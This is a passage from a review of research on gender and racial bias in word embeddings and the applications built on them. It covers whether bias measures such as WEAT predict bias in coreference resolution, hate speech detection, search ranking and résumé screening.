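Every bias score improved, but most of the preference for stereotyped sentences remained. On StereoSet, the best result moved the score less than a fifth of the way to 50%.

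The models kept their general ability mainly because the adapter was usually off. In Phi-4-mini, it switched on for 0.96% of the inputs from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. When Lan and colleagues left it always on, GSM8K accuracy fell to 77.71%, and accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 77.15% to 69.21%. Llama's 3.21-point drop on GSM8K is puzzling because the switch works the same way for every model, so the adapter should have affected too few of the maths problems to cause a loss that large.

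## Whether bias in the vectors predicts bias in applications

Word vectors mostly affect people through software that uses them to rank search results, moderate comments or shortlist job applicants. Much of the work on debiasing therefore assumes that reducing bias in the vectors will make such software fairer. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) wrote that they knew of no research confirming this assumption, although they counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 alone that used WEAT or its sentence version, SEAT.

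Researchers call a measure of bias intrinsic if it uses only the vectors, as WEAT does, and extrinsic if it compares how an application treats different groups. If bias in the vectors predicts bias in applications, the two kinds of measure should rise and fall together.

### Changing the vectors and testing the application

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained word2vec and fastText embeddings with bias raised or lowered in steps, and built applications on each version. They changed the bias either by deleting sentences before training or by adjusting the vectors afterwards. Deleting stereotypical sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", lowers the bias, while deleting sentences about male housekeepers raises it. To adjust the trained vectors, they used an algorithm called Attract-Repel, which can push "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst", or the reverse. They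 avoided hard debiasing because it leaves most words with the same neighbours, so they expected it to improve WEAT scores without affecting applications.

One application was coreference resolution, which decides whom a pronoun refers to. A typical sentence in the WinoBias test set is "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." Each sentence also appears with the other pronoun, and a fair system should do equally well on both versions. The other application was hate speech detection, where the researchers compared tweets aimed at men with tweets aimed at women. They measured gaps in recall (the share of real cases the system finds) and in precision (the share of its positive answers that are right). Low recall leaves a group exposed to abuse, and low precision means the system flags harmless tweets.

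In Spanish, they tested only hate speech detection, because Spanish marks gender on nouns, which makes the pronoun puzzles trivial. They also had to rewrite the Spanish version of WEAT because nearly all its nouns for maths, science and the arts were grammatically feminine, and this made the results misleading.

No correlation held across all the tasks and languages. The clearest was a moderate positive one for English coreference with word2vec, and it disappeared with fastText. FastText builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling, so changing one word also affects others that share those fragments. For English hate speech, there was no overall correlation. With recall, this was because the correlation was moderately positive when the researchers moved finished vectors and moderately negative when they deleted sentences, and the two trends cancelled out. In Spanish, gender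 bias in the vectors never correlated positively with gender bias in the hate speech detector.

Even before any changes to the embeddings, the training method affected whether the English detector was less precise for tweets aimed at men or at women. Precision for tweets aimed at men was 10 points higher with fastText but 4 points lower with word2vec.

### Using the same words in both measures

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the measures used for embeddings and for applications had often tested different biases. For example, one of the WEAT tests compares maths with the arts, whereas WinoBias is about occupations such as physician and secretary. They repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings, but took the words for WEAT from the data used to test each application.

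With matched words, the rank correlation between WEAT and the gap in coreference performance was between 0.83 and 0.91 for both fastText and word2vec, compared with between −0.22 and 0.11 with the standard WEAT lists. For hate speech detection, correlations stayed between −0.23 and 0.33 even with matched words, both for comparisons between men and women and for comparisons between tweets in African American and white dialects. Katô and Miyao suggest that a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so it is hard to predict from individual word vectors how a detector will classify it. In the WinoBias coreference test, by contrast, the system only has to link a pronoun to one of two occupations, which is close to what WEAT measures.

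The strong result for coreference is narrow because Katô and Miyao changed the bias using expanded versions of the same word lists that they then used to measure it. In the matched experiment, they deliberately moved the WinoBias occupations towards or away from male and female words. The result shows that moving particular words changes a system's answers about those words, but not that WEAT can predict which of two ordinary embeddings will lead to fairer software.

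A good WEAT score didn't guarantee a fair system either. When WEAT was zero, the coreference system still had a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Katô and Miyao warn against using WEAT instead of testing the application.

### What the application learns for itself

The remaining gap may come partly from the application's own training data. The coreference system learned from OntoNotes, a collection of annotated texts, and could have picked up stereotypes there whatever vectors it started with.

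Data from a recruitment program show this effect more directly. *ConFit v2* (2025) describes a program that learns to match résumés to jobs from past applications, 72% of them from men. Its developers normally remove personal details. When they put gender back into the training data, the gender gap in the program's rankings widened by about 10%, or by about 6% with a training method that used harder examples of unsuitable matches. Only about 15% of the résumés included the applicant's gender, so the test may understate what a program could learn from complete data.

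An application can also use gender information that remains in the vectors after debiasing, as Gonen and Goldberg warned. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, tested this with nine embedding models, from GloVe to two of OpenAI's. They used 24,000 artificial applicants, each with a short biography, numerical data such as education and experience, and two suitability scores, one fair and one biased by gender. They trained a neural network to predict the biased scores, as an employer might train one on biased past decisions. The researchers then counted how many of the 100 applicants with the highest fair scores appeared in the network's top 100.

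They tried two remedies. The first removed names, pronouns and titles from the biographies. The second used adversarial training to hide gender, applied to the scoring network and not the embeddings. The table shows the results for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.

| Biographies | Training | Best men found | Best women found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.9% | 47.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 95.9% | 56.9% |
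| Gender words removed | Ordinary | 85.7% | 70.6% |
| Gender words removed | Adversarial | 83.7% | 72.5% |

Editing the text helped more than adversarial training. Once the gender words were gone, adversarial training narrowed the gap for five of the nine models and widened it for the other four.

A classifier could still identify the applicant's gender from the edited profiles with 74.5% to 80.2% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. But the models that revealed the most gender did not produce the most unequal shortlists. Text-embedding-3-large revealed the most, yet with ordinary training its gap between men and women was about average, at 15 points. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was among the least revealing and had the largest gap, 21 points. The experiment can't rule out a relationship, because it used only nine models and shortlists of 100, and the researchers tuned each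 network separately. Still, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch with older vectors. The experiment shows how biased decisions can pass through an embedding-based system, but it can't show how large the effect is at any real employer, because the applicants and the bias in their scores were artificial.

### Stereotypes in search rankings

Some software compares vectors directly, so there are fewer steps where the bias can change. For example, a simple search engine can average the vectors of the words in a query, do the same for each document, and rank the documents by their cosine similarity to the query.

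*Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* defines a measure of whether such an engine answers female-leaning queries with female-leaning documents and male-leaning queries with male-leaning ones. A query's score is the average position of its words on the male-female line. A document's score is the same average, leaving out words that also occur in the query. The scores of the listed documents are then averaged, with a weight of 1 / log₂(rank + 1), so the first document has a weight of 1 and the second about 0.63. The final measure is the slope of the best-fitting line that predicts the list's score from the query's score:

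slope = covariance of query scores and list scores / variance of query scores

For example, if queries at −0.10 and 0.10 bring up lists at −0.02 and 0.02, the slope is 0.2.

A positive slope isn't necessarily a fault, because a good answer to a query about osteoporosis, for example, will often mention women. The study therefore used 249 queries on about 528,000 news documents, where human assessors had already judged which documents were relevant to each query. An ideal engine that returned exactly the relevant documents had a slope of 0.085. The table shows how far four engines that use embeddings exceeded this.

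| Engine | Slope above ideal | After hard debiasing | Relevant documents in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word2vec vectors | 84% | 62% | 17% |
| Average of fastText vectors | 46% | 35% | 15% |
| MatchPyramid (neural network) | 6% | 6% | 29% |
| DRMM (neural network) | 28% | 25% | 46% |

Three engines that only match words and don't use embeddings were 4% to 11% above the ideal. The two neural networks used the same word2vec vectors as the first engine but added much less bias, probably because they learned to give the gender direction little weight. Training an application can therefore reduce a bias as well as add one. The engines that reinforced stereotypes most were also the worst at finding relevant documents, so few people would want to use them.

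Part of the 84% comes from using word2vec both to rank the documents and to measure the result. When the researchers measured with the male-female line from fastText instead, the first engine was 62% above the ideal. A separate count of male and female words confirmed that this engine tended to return too many documents about men for male-leaning queries and too many about women for female-leaning ones.

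The measure can be wrong about individual queries. "Child labor" was among the most female-leaning queries because "labor" can also mean giving birth. The study also had no human users, so it shows that rankings can follow stereotypes but not whether reading them changes people's beliefs.

### Matching résumés to jobs

Embedding models can also rank applicants by the cosine between a résumé and a job description. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models based on the language model Mistral-7B, with 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They put different first names on the same résumés, always with the surname Williams, and selected the 10% of résumés closest to each job description. For each model and occupation, they tested whether one group was selected significantly more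 often.

White names were favoured in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names were favoured in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. White men's names were favoured over Black men's names in every test.

These preferences did not follow occupational stereotypes. Engineering was one of the few occupations in which a model favoured women's names, although only about 15% of the engineers in that category are women. The closeness of "engineer" to "he" would therefore have predicted the ranking poorly.

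The result for race depended on how common the names were. Wilson and Caliskan had chosen White names that were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large text collection as the Black names, to reflect the US population. When they used equally frequent names, the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may have been responding to how rare a name was as well as to race. A bias against rare names would still disadvantage Black applicants more often in the United States.

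Statistical significance is also a poor measure of the size of a disadvantage. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data by dividing the lower of two groups' selection rates by the higher. Under the "80% rule", a common rule of thumb for discrimination in hiring, a ratio below 0.8 counts as unfair. When GritLM, one of the models, ranked White and Black men, shortlists of 50 had an average ratio of 0.763, and 55.41% failed the rule. With a threshold of 0.666, 20.72% failed.

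For comparison, if an employer picked 50 people at random from two large groups of equal size, the ratio would average about 0.81, and about 48% of the shortlists would fail the 80% rule. This comparison is rough because the candidates are not independent, as the same résumés appear under many names. The ratio also doesn't show which group did worse. The original tests are better evidence of a consistent preference for White men, while the reanalysis suggests that the effect on a typical shortlist may be hard to distinguish from chance.

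Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, audited commercial embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral, using 154 job postings and both generated and real résumés. They based their set-up on interviews with companies that use language models in hiring. The favoured group differed between models, so an audit of one model can't establish whom another will favour. With Cohere's model, White women were the largest group in the top 10% of résumés 48% of the time, and Black men 4%. With Mistral's, White men were the largest group 73% of the time, and White women 5%.

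Seshadri and colleagues also took résumés ranked in the top five for a job and replaced the name on each with one from another group. On average, 46% of these résumés dropped out of the top five. These drops may not all reflect discrimination, because the models were sometimes about as sensitive to changes that had nothing to do with race or gender: swapping one name for another from the same group, adding ten typing errors, and replacing line breaks with spaces. Many of the résumés may have been so close in score that almost any change could reorder them. The test also covers only résumés that started in the top five, so it misses any gains for résumés ranked lower.

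All three studies simulate an employer who shortlists by cosine similarity alone. Real recruiters may also use other information, read further down the list or overrule the ranking, and Wilson and Caliskan note that most commercial screening tools are closed to outside researchers. The studies show that a name can change which applicants a recruiter sees, but they do not measure how often it changes who gets the job.
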